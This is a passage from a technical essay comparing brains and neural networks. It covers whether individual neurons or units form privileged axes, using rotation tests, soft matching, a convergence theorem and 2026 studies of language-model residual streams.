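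The size of outliers varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Where the outliers were large, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. A measure such as the participation ratio would then reflect the outliers almost entirely.

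### Kurtosis and clustered tuning

The kurtosis test and the test for clusters of neurons in cortex both check whether a population looks as it would after a random rotation. The kurtosis test uses the distribution of values across all units for a single input, so it requires no list of variables. The cluster test describes each neuron by how its response changes with several variables the experimenter has chosen.

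The first test would detect an outlier dimension with a constant value of 100, but the second would not, because the dimension's response doesn't change with any variable. Clustered neurons can produce the opposite result. In the earlier example, half of 100 neurons responded only to colour and half only to shape. A stimulus with a colour value of 1 and a shape value of 0 gives 50 ones and 50 zeros, which have a kurtosis of 1, so a researcher looking only for kurtosis above 3 would miss the clusters.

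High kurtosis would also be hard to interpret in cortex. At most moments, a few neurons fire fast and many hardly fire, so the kurtosis of their firing rates will usually exceed 3. This distinguishes the neuron axes from rotated ones, but it may only mean that some cells are more excitable than others. Putting every neuron on the same scale would remove that difference, and doing the same to the coordinates of a language model would shrink its constant outliers. Any remaining heavy tails would be better evidence that the coordinates carry different content.

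### Privileged directions without a privileged basis

The stream has many special directions that are unrelated to its coordinates. Each row u of the output matrix W_U is a direction for one token, and that token's logit is the dot product of u and the stream vector x. A rotation R of the stream turns u into Ru and x into Rx, which leaves the logit unchanged because (Ru) · (Rx) = u · x. The token's direction is special because of its relation to the model's other weights and activations, and would remain so even if a rotation removed every outlier.

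The token directions do not form a privileged basis. The models studied in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but their residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a basis for it can have only 768 axes. The token directions are also not perpendicular to one another.

Oskin finds that most of the models' intermediate work happens away from the direction of their eventual answer. At every layer, attention's additions to the stream, once passed through the output matrix, pointed 75 to 96 degrees away from the final logits. Attention averages information across tokens, and Oskin argues that averaging along the directions the output matrix uses would blur the predictions. Rotating attention's values 10 degrees towards those directions did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. The difference almost disappeared when each token kept its own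 value, without averaging.

The intermediate directions have little effect on the logits that decide the answer, which is enough for the argument. Oskin describes them as directions that the output matrix discards, which is too strong if it means they affect no logit at all, because 50,257 token directions will generally span all 768 dimensions. Two models trained from different seeds read out answers in similar ways but carried their intermediate content in nearly perpendicular directions, so the placement of that content within the stream seems largely arbitrary.

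*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports a related pattern in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The direction of the token a model is about to predict was nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the stream varied most. For prompts that call for a one-word answer, the structure closest to the prediction filled fewer than 20 effective dimensions, even in streams with thousands of dimensions. The prediction direction changes with every token, so it can't serve as a fixed axis. Guda's measurements use projections and variances, and would give the same results in a rotated copy of each model.

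### Signals between brain areas

Communication between areas of cortex also seems to use only some of the available directions. João Semedo and colleagues (2019) recorded from groups of neurons in the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, of anaesthetised macaques. They predicted the fluctuations in V2 from those in V1, using a regression that allowed only a limited number of directions in V1 to contribute. A few directions were enough, fewer than were needed to predict the activity of other V1 neurons. The directions that best predicted V2 were not those in which V1 itself varied most. Semedo and colleagues called the predictive directions a *communication subspace*.

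In the models Oskin studied, each attention head forms its queries from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional residual stream, so changes perpendicular to that subspace leave the queries unchanged. Similarly, V1 activity can change along directions outside the communication subspace without affecting what V2 receives. If we rotate the V1 recordings, the regression weights rotate too and the number of directions stays the same, so finding a communication subspace doesn't show whether the neuron axes are special.

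Signals from V1 reach V2 along the axons of individual cells, and only some V1 cells send axons there. Each axon carries the spikes of one neuron, which fires when its input crosses a threshold. In this respect, the axons resemble the outputs of MLP neurons more than the residual stream. To rotate the signals between the areas, each axon would have to carry a mixture of many cells' activity, including negative amounts, and every synapse in V2 would have to change to match.

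Unlike the connection from V1 to V2, the stream is also common to all the blocks. Each block adds to the same vector, and later blocks can use what any earlier block added. Because these additions are linear, the stream carries a rotated signal as accurately as the original. The nearest equivalent in cortex may be the total current that V1's synapses deliver to V2, which is also a sum of many contributions. But each contribution enters a particular V2 cell, often on a particular dendritic branch, and that cell's threshold acts on the sum it receives.

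## Rotation tests in sensory cortex and vision networks

Most measures for comparing one brain with another, or a brain with an artificial network, give the same result after a rotation, as does the search for a communication subspace. Since 2023, Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams and colleagues have developed comparisons that do depend on the axes. To test whether two systems have converged on the same axes, they rotate one and check whether it then matches the other less well. The test works the same way for neurons, units, and voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain.

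### Why common comparisons miss a rotation

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) begins with a table of the distances between activation vectors, one for each pair of stimuli. The researcher makes a table for each system and correlates the two. Since a rotation preserves distances, a rotated system has exactly the same table as the original. (Some versions of RSA correlate two activation vectors across neurons instead of measuring the distance between them. This subtracts each vector's mean, so, as with LayerNorm, only rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed leave the table unchanged.)

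Linear regression predicts each neuron in one system from a weighted sum of the units in the other. Let X be a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and let w be the weights, so that the prediction is Xw. If we replace X with a rotated copy XQ, the weights Qᵀw give XQQᵀw, which is Xw again. Many researchers use ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, but this sum is the same for Qᵀw as for w. For a target that copies neuron 1 in the earlier example with two pictures, weights of 1 and 0 on the native axes give the same prediction as weights of 0.71 and −0.71 on the rotated ones.

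Other measures are designed to be unaffected by rotation. The Procrustes distance, for example, is the distance that remains between two systems after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible.

### Matching one axis at a time

The rotation test replaces the weighted sum with a single partner. De Varda and colleagues, who credit the procedure to Khosla's group, describe it as follows for two systems X and Y that have received the same stimuli:

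1. For each unit in Y, find the unit in X whose responses correlate with it most strongly on one part of the stimuli.
2. Measure the correlation of each pair on the remaining stimuli, and average over the pairs.
3. Rotate X and repeat.

Separate stimuli are necessary in step 2 because the best of several thousand candidates will correlate fairly well with almost anything by luck.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, rotate the axes gradually by drawing a random rotation Q and calculating its fractional powers, Q^α = exp(α log Q). A rotation in many dimensions turns vectors within separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α multiplies each angle by α. Increasing α from 0 to 1 moves the axes from their native positions to the full rotation. The match between X and Y should get worse as α increases if their native axes have converged, and stay about the same if X's native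 axes have no special relation to Y's.

Suppose X has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance and Y has the same units in a different order. In the native basis, the average match is 1. After a full random rotation of X, each unit in Y has a typical correlation of 0.1 with a given rotated axis and only about 0.27 with the best-matching one. The drop is much smaller in practice, partly because real units share signals. If every unit responds more to bright pictures, many rotated axes will too, and they will match units in another system for that reason alone.

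Giving each unit its best partner has a drawback when the systems differ in size. Khosla and Williams imagine networks X and Y with three units each and nothing in common, and a network Z that contains copies of all six. Every unit in X has a perfect partner in Z, as does every unit in Y, so Z looks identical to two networks that are completely unlike each other. In general, a very wide layer will seem similar to everything. Their *soft matching* score avoids this by spreading the pairings over all the units. It is the largest possible value of

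Σ P_ij r_ij,

where r_ij is the correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of the other, and P_ij is the weight given to that pair. The weights can't be negative, and they must add up to 1/N_x for each of the N_x units in the first network and to 1/N_y for each of the N_y units in the second. Every unit therefore counts, including those without a good partner. Z now scores 0.5 against both X and Y, because half of its units match nothing. With networks of equal size, the score is simply the average correlation after the best one-to-one pairing.

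A rotation test can still use the simpler matching, because the rotated copy has as many axes as the original and so gets the same advantage from width.

### Convergence in trained vision networks

Khosla and Williams first looked at the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer, most of which resemble edge detectors. After a random rotation, hardly any did. They then ran the rotation test on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Two copies of ResNet20, trained from different random starting points, matched best in their native bases, and the match worsened steadily as one network's basis was rotated. This held in early and late layers, and also when the second network had a different architecture or was trained on a different set of images with 100 classes.

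Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, seem to contradict this. They also compared ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting points, reordering the units of one network to correlate as closely as possible with those of the other. To test whether units correspond more closely in wider networks, they tried versions up to 32 times the normal width. The correlation hardly changed and stayed well below 1, so they concluded that networks can be equally accurate without sharing a unique basis.

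The two results are compatible because they compare the native match with different standards. Khosla and Williams found that it was better than the match after a rotation, while Brown and colleagues found that it fell far short of perfect agreement.

Brown and colleagues also found that, at all but the narrowest width, two untrained networks with random weights matched each other better than two trained ones. This finding fits less well with the idea that training makes axes converge, and it means a better match in the native basis could be partly due to the architecture. A ReLU unit's responses are zero for some stimuli and have a long tail of positive values, whereas a random mixture of many units doesn't have this distribution. Two ReLU units from different networks may correlate better than a unit and a mixture partly for that reason. Isolating the effect of learning would require running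 the rotation test on untrained pairs as well and comparing the drop in match with that of trained pairs.

Many bases work, but not every basis does. Godfrey and colleagues had already found that a classifier recovers poorly when one layer is rotated and frozen. Brown and colleagues took each layer of a trained network in turn, rotated it before its nonlinearity, froze it and retrained the layers above. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

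Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra term in the objective that either rewarded or penalised matching the axes of a reference network, as measured by soft matching. For every layer they tried, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away from it, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They take this as evidence that privileged axes help a network perform under constraints such as ReLU. However, soft matching depends on geometry as well as axes, so a network penalised for matching may lose useful geometry too. A cleaner comparison would push one set of networks towards the reference and another towards a rotated copy of it, which would have the same geometry but different axes.

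Networks can also develop matching axes because they share early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start. Freezing just two blocks made units in the later layers of the two networks correspond much more closely, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. The axes of later layers therefore depend partly on those of earlier ones. This affects comparisons between animals, which do not start from independent random weights. Two macaques have similar eyes, genes and development, so they might share axes in higher visual areas even if the task did not require them.

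### Axes shared by brains and networks

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that brains and artificial networks have matching axes, which shared development can't explain. The full study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers studied several types of neural data from different brain systems, and convolutional networks trained on natural sights or sounds. Axes were consistent between individuals, between networks that differed in architecture and learning objective, and between a brain system and networks trained on the same sense.

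Parts of human visual cortex respond selectively to faces, places and food. Similar axes arise in the networks, so they can form even when these categories don't matter to the system that learns them. The categories' importance to people may still influence the networks through the training images, because people choose what to photograph and often photograph faces and meals.

Khosla and colleagues also report three computational advantages of the native axes: fewer active neurons, less wiring to downstream cells, and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. For example, if a stimulus activates 5 of 100 neurons at a strength of 1, a random rotation spreads that activity across nearly all 100 axes, with a typical magnitude of about 0.22. The wiring argument is the same one discussed earlier in connection with energy use.

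The advantage in generalisation depends on the readout. A readout fitted by ridge regression generalises equally well however the axes are rotated. A readout with few connections does better if the variable it needs lies on a few axes, because it has fewer possibilities to choose between. In 2004, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proved a similar result for artificial learners. When only a few of many inputs matter, a learner that favours small sets of inputs needs a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the total number of inputs, while a learner whose results don't depend on rotation can need a number that grows in proportion to that total. A cortical cell has a limited number of synapses, so the comparison is reasonable, but only if the variables that matter to behaviour tend to lie along native axes.

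Measures that depend on the axes can also distinguish models that other measures rank similarly. Khosla and Williams compared four networks trained to recognise objects with human brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The dataset contains the responses of eight volunteers who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over a year, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New AI can reconstruct what you're looking at by reading brain activity*. Khosla and Williams used 1,000 pictures that four of the volunteers had each seen three times. Linear regression ranked the networks similarly in three visual pathways. Under soft matching, all four networks resembled the ventral pathway, which is important for recognising objects, more than the other two pathways. The two purely convolutional networks also matched the ventral pathway better than the two that used a transformer.

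The layers that Khosla and Williams compared have different kinds of axes. In the convolutional networks, the second-to-last layer follows a ReLU. In the transformers, it comes from the residual stream, which, by the symmetry test, we can rotate freely. The transformers may score lower because nothing in their architecture fixes those axes, even if they contain equally brain-like information. Their lower scores therefore don't show that convolutional networks process images more as the brain does.

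In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) looked at this more closely in one person from the same dataset. They predicted voxel responses from all the units in a layer, kept only the units with the largest weights, and refitted the prediction. If a small share of the units does nearly as well as the whole layer, the useful signal is concentrated on a few axes. They compared the native basis with random rotations and with the principal components, which concentrate variance as much as possible. In some vision transformers, the native basis did as well as the principal components, although no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the layer's output.

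Transformers with the same architecture had much more concentrated signals when trained to match pictures with captions, or trained without labels, than when trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Robinson and Bonner suggest that an optimiser that adjusts each weight separately, as Adam does, may be responsible, and that learning in the brain might produce specialised neurons in a similar way. A few very large coordinates, like those in language models, could also explain part of the pattern, since they would make the native basis resemble the principal components.

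Finding a network unit for each voxel or neuron doesn't show how many network units have no counterpart in the brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* describes a study by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in which vision networks predicted recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units poorly. Comparisons between brains showed no such imbalance. Even when a unit and a brain region respond to the same category, they may respond differently. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) reports consistent differences of this kind.

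### The voxel objection

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, not spikes. The voxels in the Natural Scenes Dataset are 1.8 millimetres across, or 5.8 cubic millimetres. At 20,000 to 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a plausible range for human cortex, a voxel filled with grey matter contains very roughly 100,000 to 300,000 neurons. So when voxel axes match between two people, the matching units are large groups of neighbouring cells.

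The averaging hides almost everything about the axes of the individual neurons. If we treat a voxel's signal as the mean firing rate of its n neurons, any rotation that keeps the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed leaves the signal unchanged for every stimulus. With 100,000 neurons, this allows rotation in 99,999 dimensions. In a hypothetical voxel with just three neurons, each fires at 13 spikes per second for its own category of picture (faces, hands or food) and at 10 for the others. If we turn the axes by 90 degrees around (1, 1, 1), a face produces rates of 11, 12.7 and 9.3 instead of 13, 10 and 10. Each neuron now fires at a different rate for each category, but the mean is still 11 for every picture.

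If cells with similar responses lie close together, each voxel reflects their shared tuning, whereas a random rotation of the voxel axes blends signals from distant parts of the tissue. Voxel axes can therefore be privileged because similar cells are neighbours, whether each cell responds to one thing or several. Saving wiring is a good reason for cells with similar connections to lie together, and it doesn't require the individual cell to be the unit of coding.

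A voxel is certainly not the right unit of description, because its borders depend on how the person's head lay in the scanner. A grid shifted by half a voxel would probably give axes that match other people's equally well. Comparing the original voxels with mixtures of their immediate neighbours, instead of mixtures from the whole region, would show how fine-grained the shared structure is.

The averaging can also hide neurons that do specialise. In the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys, cells that prefer the same orientation form columns. In mice and rats, cells with different preferences are intermingled, so a large enough voxel would contain similar proportions of each kind and show hardly any preference, although each cell has a clear one.

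Electrodes inside the skull don't necessarily isolate single neurons. *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* (2025), which finds structure common to different patients, measures high-frequency electrical power around each recording contact. The paper cautions that this signal is the combined firing of nearby cells and must be distinguished from the activity of individual neurons.

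### Recordings from single cells

Researchers often describe each high-level visual neuron as having a preferred axis in a space of image features, so that its firing changes roughly in proportion as a picture changes along that axis. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in the visual area V4 this way, and cites earlier work in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao modelled face-selective cells in monkeys with a face space of about 50 dimensions. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports the same kind of code in more than 40 per cent of recording channels in the human fusiform gyrus. A channel in a neighbouring region tracked the difference between animate and inanimate things.

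The phrase "axis coding" makes these findings sound like evidence for privileged neuron axes, but they aren't evidence of that on their own. If neuron k fires at a rate of a_k · f + b_k, where f lists the image features, a mixture of neurons with weights q_k responds as

(Σ q_k a_k) · f + Σ q_k b_k.

A weighted sum of linear responses is another linear response with its own preferred axis, so every rotated copy of the population also uses an axis code. The neuron axes are special only if the neurons' preferred axes a_k fall where those of random mixtures would not, for instance if they cluster, recur in other animals, or line up with the axes of an independent model. It is not yet known whether the preferred axes of many V4 neurons reduce to a small shared set.

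Irina Higgins and colleagues (2021) compared single neurons in a face-selective area of macaque cortex with single units in a network trained without neural data. They used recordings from 159 neurons, made while the monkeys saw 2,100 faces, and trained the network, a β-VAE, on pictures of faces. Single units in its compressed code tended to vary with one recognisable property, such as age or gender. They found a strong correspondence between individual units and individual neurons, closer than for several other models, including a hand-built model of faces and deep classifiers. They could also reconstruct unfamiliar faces from the responses of a few cells.

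No ReLU acts on the units of this code, so something else must single out their axes. A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder, which describes each picture by a mean μᵢ and a noise variance σᵢ² for every unit i. It then reconstructs the picture from a noisy sample. In addition to reconstruction errors, it minimises β times

½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

A rotation doesn't change the sum of the μᵢ², but the terms with σᵢ² favour particular axes because the noise is independent from unit to unit. Suppose the decoder needs one facial property to within a noise variance of 0.01 and can tolerate a variance of 1 in another. If each property has its own unit, the variances are 0.01 and 1, and the noise terms come to 1.81. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the noise in the important property is the average of the two units' variances. Both units must now have a variance of 0.01, and the noise terms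 double to 3.62. The rotated code is as informative about the important property but has a larger penalty, and β multiplies the difference.

If both properties require the same precision, their noise has the same variance in every direction, so rotation does not increase the training loss, at least in this simplified case. The training objective therefore separates properties by how precisely the network must represent them. In practice, these properties often correspond to words like "age", but this is not guaranteed.

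The voxel objection doesn't apply to the match with single neurons in this area, because the match doesn't rely on averages over neighbouring cells. But the evidence is narrower than that from the scans, because cells in a face-selective area are already a specialised group and the monkeys saw only faces. The comparison with other models also doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because the models differ in the information they encode as well. Rotating the β-VAE's code and matching it to the neurons again would change the axes while keeping the information the same.

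Recordings that would allow a rotation test on human neurons are becoming available. KIOS's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) describes a study of individual neurons in the ventral temporal cortex of 16 patients. About 40 per cent of the neurons that responded to an object became active again when the patient imagined it. We can't learn much from this reactivation alone about whether single neurons are privileged axes, because if a whole activation vector returns, so does every mixture of its coordinates. But the patients saw hundreds of pictures, so researchers could test whether single neurons match across people better than mixtures of neurons do.

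*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) discusses the possibility that brains as well as networks use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons. If so, no rotation could put every feature on its own axis, because a rotated basis has only as many axes as there are neurons, and they are all perpendicular. Even with perfect single-cell recordings, the native basis might then outperform all its rotations and still be a poor list of what the population represents.

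### When matching content forces matching axes

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a mathematical reason for axes to converge. They build on Cao and Yamins's (2024) informal principle that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways, so their solutions will be more similar.

They consider two networks, A and B, in which each layer calculates a vector z of weighted inputs and applies ReLU or a similar function to each coordinate. The networks are *weakly* aligned at a layer if one formula,

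z_B = T z_A + a,

converts A's vector into B's for every input, where T is a matrix that never maps two different vectors to the same one. This is the kind of match that linear regression looks for. They are *strongly* aligned if, in addition, the conversion pairs up individual coordinates, so that each coordinate of A becomes a coordinate of B after multiplication by a constant.

Weak alignment at one layer allows any rotation, but weak alignment at two adjacent layers generally doesn't, according to Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, because ReLU has a kink. Suppose network A has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and network B has the same two rotated by 45 degrees, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. If z₂ stays at 1 while z₁ increases from −2 to 2, the output of A's ReLU layer bends once, at z₁ = 0, where its first unit switches on. B's output bends twice, at z₁ = −1 and z₁ = 1, where its own units cross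 zero. The next layer in each network can stretch, shift and add these outputs but can't move the bends, so the two networks cannot be weakly aligned after the ReLU, even though they were before it.

Conversely, if the networks are weakly aligned at both layers, they must bend in the same places. So on every surface z_j = 0 where A bends, some coordinate of B must also be zero. Two linear functions, with or without a constant, that are zero on the same flat surface are multiples of each other, so that coordinate of B is a multiple of z_j. The multiple can be negative, in which case one unit is active exactly where the other is inactive.

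Smooth functions have no kink to follow, so Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), using the way its output curves.

The argument applies only to units that the task *uses*. The inputs must take the unit's value across zero, and the next layer must give the unit some weight. This excludes units whose values are always positive, on which ReLU has no effect. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by m, the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given architecture could solve it to a given standard at that layer. If A solves the task and has d units in the layer, then

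share of A's axes that match ≥ m/d.

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600, the theorem guarantees that at least 60 per cent of the axes match. If the task requires only 50, the guarantee falls to 5 per cent. It is close to 100 per cent for a minimal network, meaning one with few more units than the task requires.

Since real networks are never exactly aligned, Yamins and Nayebi also give versions in which many axes must still match approximately when weak alignment holds with a small error. In what they call zippering, two minimal solutions to a hard task that are weakly aligned at the last layer must be weakly aligned at every earlier layer too, so their axes match throughout. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable, and that the choice of similarity measure matters little when tasks are hard enough.

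They summarize the first theorem as saying that hard tasks cause privileged axes. In the terms used here, ReLU already makes the network's function depend on its axes, even when the task is easy. A hard task ensures that the network uses enough units for the axes of two solutions to agree.

### Does a brain meet the conditions?

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of weak alignment. Because the matrix T never merges two vectors, the conversion also works backwards, so B must predict A as well as A predicts B. Muzellec and Kar found that this fails between current vision networks and the neurons they recorded. Some of the failure may come from recording too few neurons, but that limit also applies to comparisons between two brains, where they found no such imbalance. The theorem may therefore suit comparisons between two animals of one species better than comparisons between an animal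 and a network.

The theorem also assumes that the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. A neuron's threshold does, although random fluctuations in its input smooth the corner, so the average response looks more like softplus than ReLU. But inputs also interact on dendrites, and a visual neuron's response often depends on how active its neighbours are. These nonlinearities mix coordinates and may produce bends that don't correspond to any one cell. The theorem also concerns feedforward layers, whereas cortical areas send signals back to earlier ones.

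Cortex is unlikely to be minimal, since animals often perform normally after losing some neurons and many cells in an area have similar tuning. Yamins and Nayebi count identical axes only once but divide by the full number of units, so if every axis existed in ten copies, the guarantee could never exceed 10 per cent. The distinct axes might all still match, but we could not infer that from m/d. Trained networks also tend to have spare units, which may be one reason Brown and colleagues found such imperfect matches. Calculating m for natural vision is also impractical, because m is a minimum over every possible network of a given design.

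Of the theorem's conditions, a brain most plausibly meets the one that requires a hard task. An animal has to recognise food, other animals and places in changing light and from any angle, and act on what it sees. But the theorem also requires both systems to solve the same task, and a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories does only a small part of what a visual cortex does.

If these conditions held, regression and soft matching should rank models similarly, but they did not in Khosla and Williams's comparison of networks with brain scans. The theorem might still hold for neurons and ReLU units, since the brain data were voxels rather than individual neurons, and some of the networks had no kink in the layer compared.

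## Rotation tests in language models

Two training runs of the same language model from different random starting points might develop the same tuning along their native axes, or they might learn the same geometry with the axes rotated at random. The symmetry of the residual stream allows either outcome. Khosla and Williams call these possibilities the convergent basis hypothesis and the arbitrary basis hypothesis. Two studies from 2026 tested them on language models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. De Varda and colleagues found that native axes agree across models slightly but consistently better than rotated ones. McCann, in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that a uniformly random rotation separates one training run from another.

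### Twelve models and three targets

De Varda and colleagues recorded the residual streams of 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters: four versions of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama 3.2, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Pythia. (Mamba carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.) They applied the rotation test from the previous section, which pairs each target unit with its single best partner. They also counted strong negative correlations as matches, which makes sense because nothing fixes the sign of a coordinate in the residual stream.

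The first test used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with the other 11 language models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. A full random rotation lowered the average match by 0.021, from 0.27 in the native basis to 0.25, and lowered the match for all 12 pairs. The second Pythia-160M matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by about as much as the others'. Sharing an architecture seems to have made the geometry more similar without making the axes agree much more.

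The second target was the human language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond to language. In two experiments, volunteers had read the same sentences in an fMRI scanner. Rotation reduced the average match between voxels and model units for all 12 models in both experiments. The average across models fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other.

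The third target was five sets of linguistic features. For three of the sets, the model read pairs of sentences or invented words, only one of which was acceptable. The other two sets contained people's ratings of more than 13,000 words.

| Feature set | Native minus random | Models with a positive gap | Match after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
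| Grammar, in 12 tasks | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings for six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Ratings for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

De Varda and colleagues use these targets to test separately whether different models converge on the same axes and whether those axes align with content. The first test compares models, so it works even if nobody knows what the axes respond to, but the second needs a list of named properties. In these models, the native basis did better than a random one on both tests.

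### The best rotation and sparse readouts

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the highest match and scored it on held-out stimuli. It matched better than the native basis for every model and every target, usually by a much larger margin than the native basis had over a random basis. They therefore call the native axes *partially canonical*.

For the linguistic features, this large shortfall is less informative than it looks. Any direction can be an axis of some rotation, so for a single yes-or-no label, the best rotation finds the best linear readout. The five feature sets contain only 23 labels and ratings, while the smallest of these streams has 768 dimensions, so one rotation can give each property an axis close to its best direction. This would explain why a single rotation shared by all the tasks did as well as a separate one for each. The shortfall means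 that no single coordinate tracks grammar as well as a linear readout of the whole stream does, which is unsurprising.

A rotation that matches another model has to fit hundreds of units at once, so the large shortfall in that comparison is more informative. The shortfall was smaller for the brain data. Across all the language voxels, random, native and best axes scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. The native score was therefore about a third of the way from the random score to the best one. The search started from the native basis and might have stopped at a local optimum, so the highest possible score could be higher than the best one found.

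The native basis also gives sparser readouts. De Varda and colleagues fitted a ridge regression from the stream to each linguistic feature and calculated the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few units have most of the weight. Kurtosis was higher in the native basis than under random rotations in every model. Rotation doesn't change the regression's predictions, so the native basis holds the same information but lets one read it from fewer coordinates.

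A sparse readout could reduce interference between features, but de Varda and colleagues did not test this. They also fitted these readouts themselves, whereas the model's own blocks read the stream through weights learned in training. A useful follow-up would check whether those weights are sparse along the same coordinates.

### Growth during training

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on untrained and trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to see how much of the gap comes from the architecture alone. They compared two models of the same size but with different seeds at 29 points during training.

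Training produces most of the gap between native and rotated axes. The gap averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 by the end. It grew at every model size, with most of the increase after about 60 billion tokens.

The overall match, by contrast, peaked after 500 to 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps in all but the smallest models, then fell and only partly recovered. In the two largest models, the geometry became more alike throughout training, as measured by representational similarity analysis, which ignores rotation. So models can grow more similar in geometry while their individual units match less well than they did earlier in training.

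### Pythia runs that look randomly rotated

Pythia-70m, one of the five sizes in that experiment, is also the main subject of McCann's study. McCann compared nine independently trained versions, each with a 512-dimensional residual stream, by fitting the rotation R that brings one run's activation vectors as close as possible to another's. This rotation is used to calculate a Procrustes distance.

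To test whether the runs needed such a rotation, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one run and applied it to the others. In the middle and later layers, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average vector. After the fitted rotation, the same SAE recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

McCann then compared R with a *Haar-random* rotation, meaning one drawn so that every rotation is equally likely. The first measure was the distance between R and the identity matrix I, calculated by squaring the differences between their entries, adding them up and taking the square root. In d dimensions, this gives

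‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2(R₁₁ + R₂₂ + … + R_dd).

The diagonal entries of a random rotation sum to nearly zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be close to √1,024 = 32. The average across 56 comparisons was 31.99.

The second measure used R's eigenvalues, which give the angles by which R rotates vectors in separate planes. Their distribution was statistically indistinguishable from that of rotations drawn uniformly at random (Haar-random rotations). A tiny transformer with 64 dimensions, trained to match brackets, gave similar results. McCann concludes that independently trained models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

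Good reconstruction after a rotation may show little more than that the covariances match. In the bracket-matching model, the SAE also recovered 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A stricter test is whether the same SAE feature becomes active on the same text in both runs. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, so a single rotation accounts for only part of the relation between two runs.

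Another of McCann's measurements is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. SAEs trained separately on different runs learned closely matching directions, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If one stream were a random rotation of the other, the SAE's directions should be rotated too, and the best match among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann explains this by proposing that the SAE's output directions agree while its input directions are rotated, but both sides work with the same activation vectors, so a rotation should affect both. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random weights and kept much of them through training, which would produce matching directions whatever the models had learned.

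### A small departure from randomness

Even if we accept the fitted rotations, neither of McCann's two main measures can rule out shared axes. Suppose the second run has the same 512 units as the first, but each is one place further along the list, with the last moved to the front. Every unit still has an exact match in the other run, but R has only zeros on its diagonal, so its distance from the identity is exactly 32. Its 512 eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle, almost exactly as expected for a random rotation. By both measures, this reordering would count as random.

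Separate training runs have no reason to put the same content at the same coordinate, so the rotation's distance from the identity is more meaningful within one run, where each coordinate keeps its place. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, McCann measured a distance of 16.8 at one layer, which implies an average diagonal entry of about 0.72. The axes drift during training, somewhat as the tuning of cortical neurons drifts over weeks, but they remain recognisable.

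McCann took one measurement that could reveal reordered axes. The distance from R to the closest reordering of the units was 29.6. If each unit in one run matched a different unit in the other with an entry of just 0.5 in R, the distance would be at most 22.6, so this result rules out a strong one-to-one correspondence between the runs.

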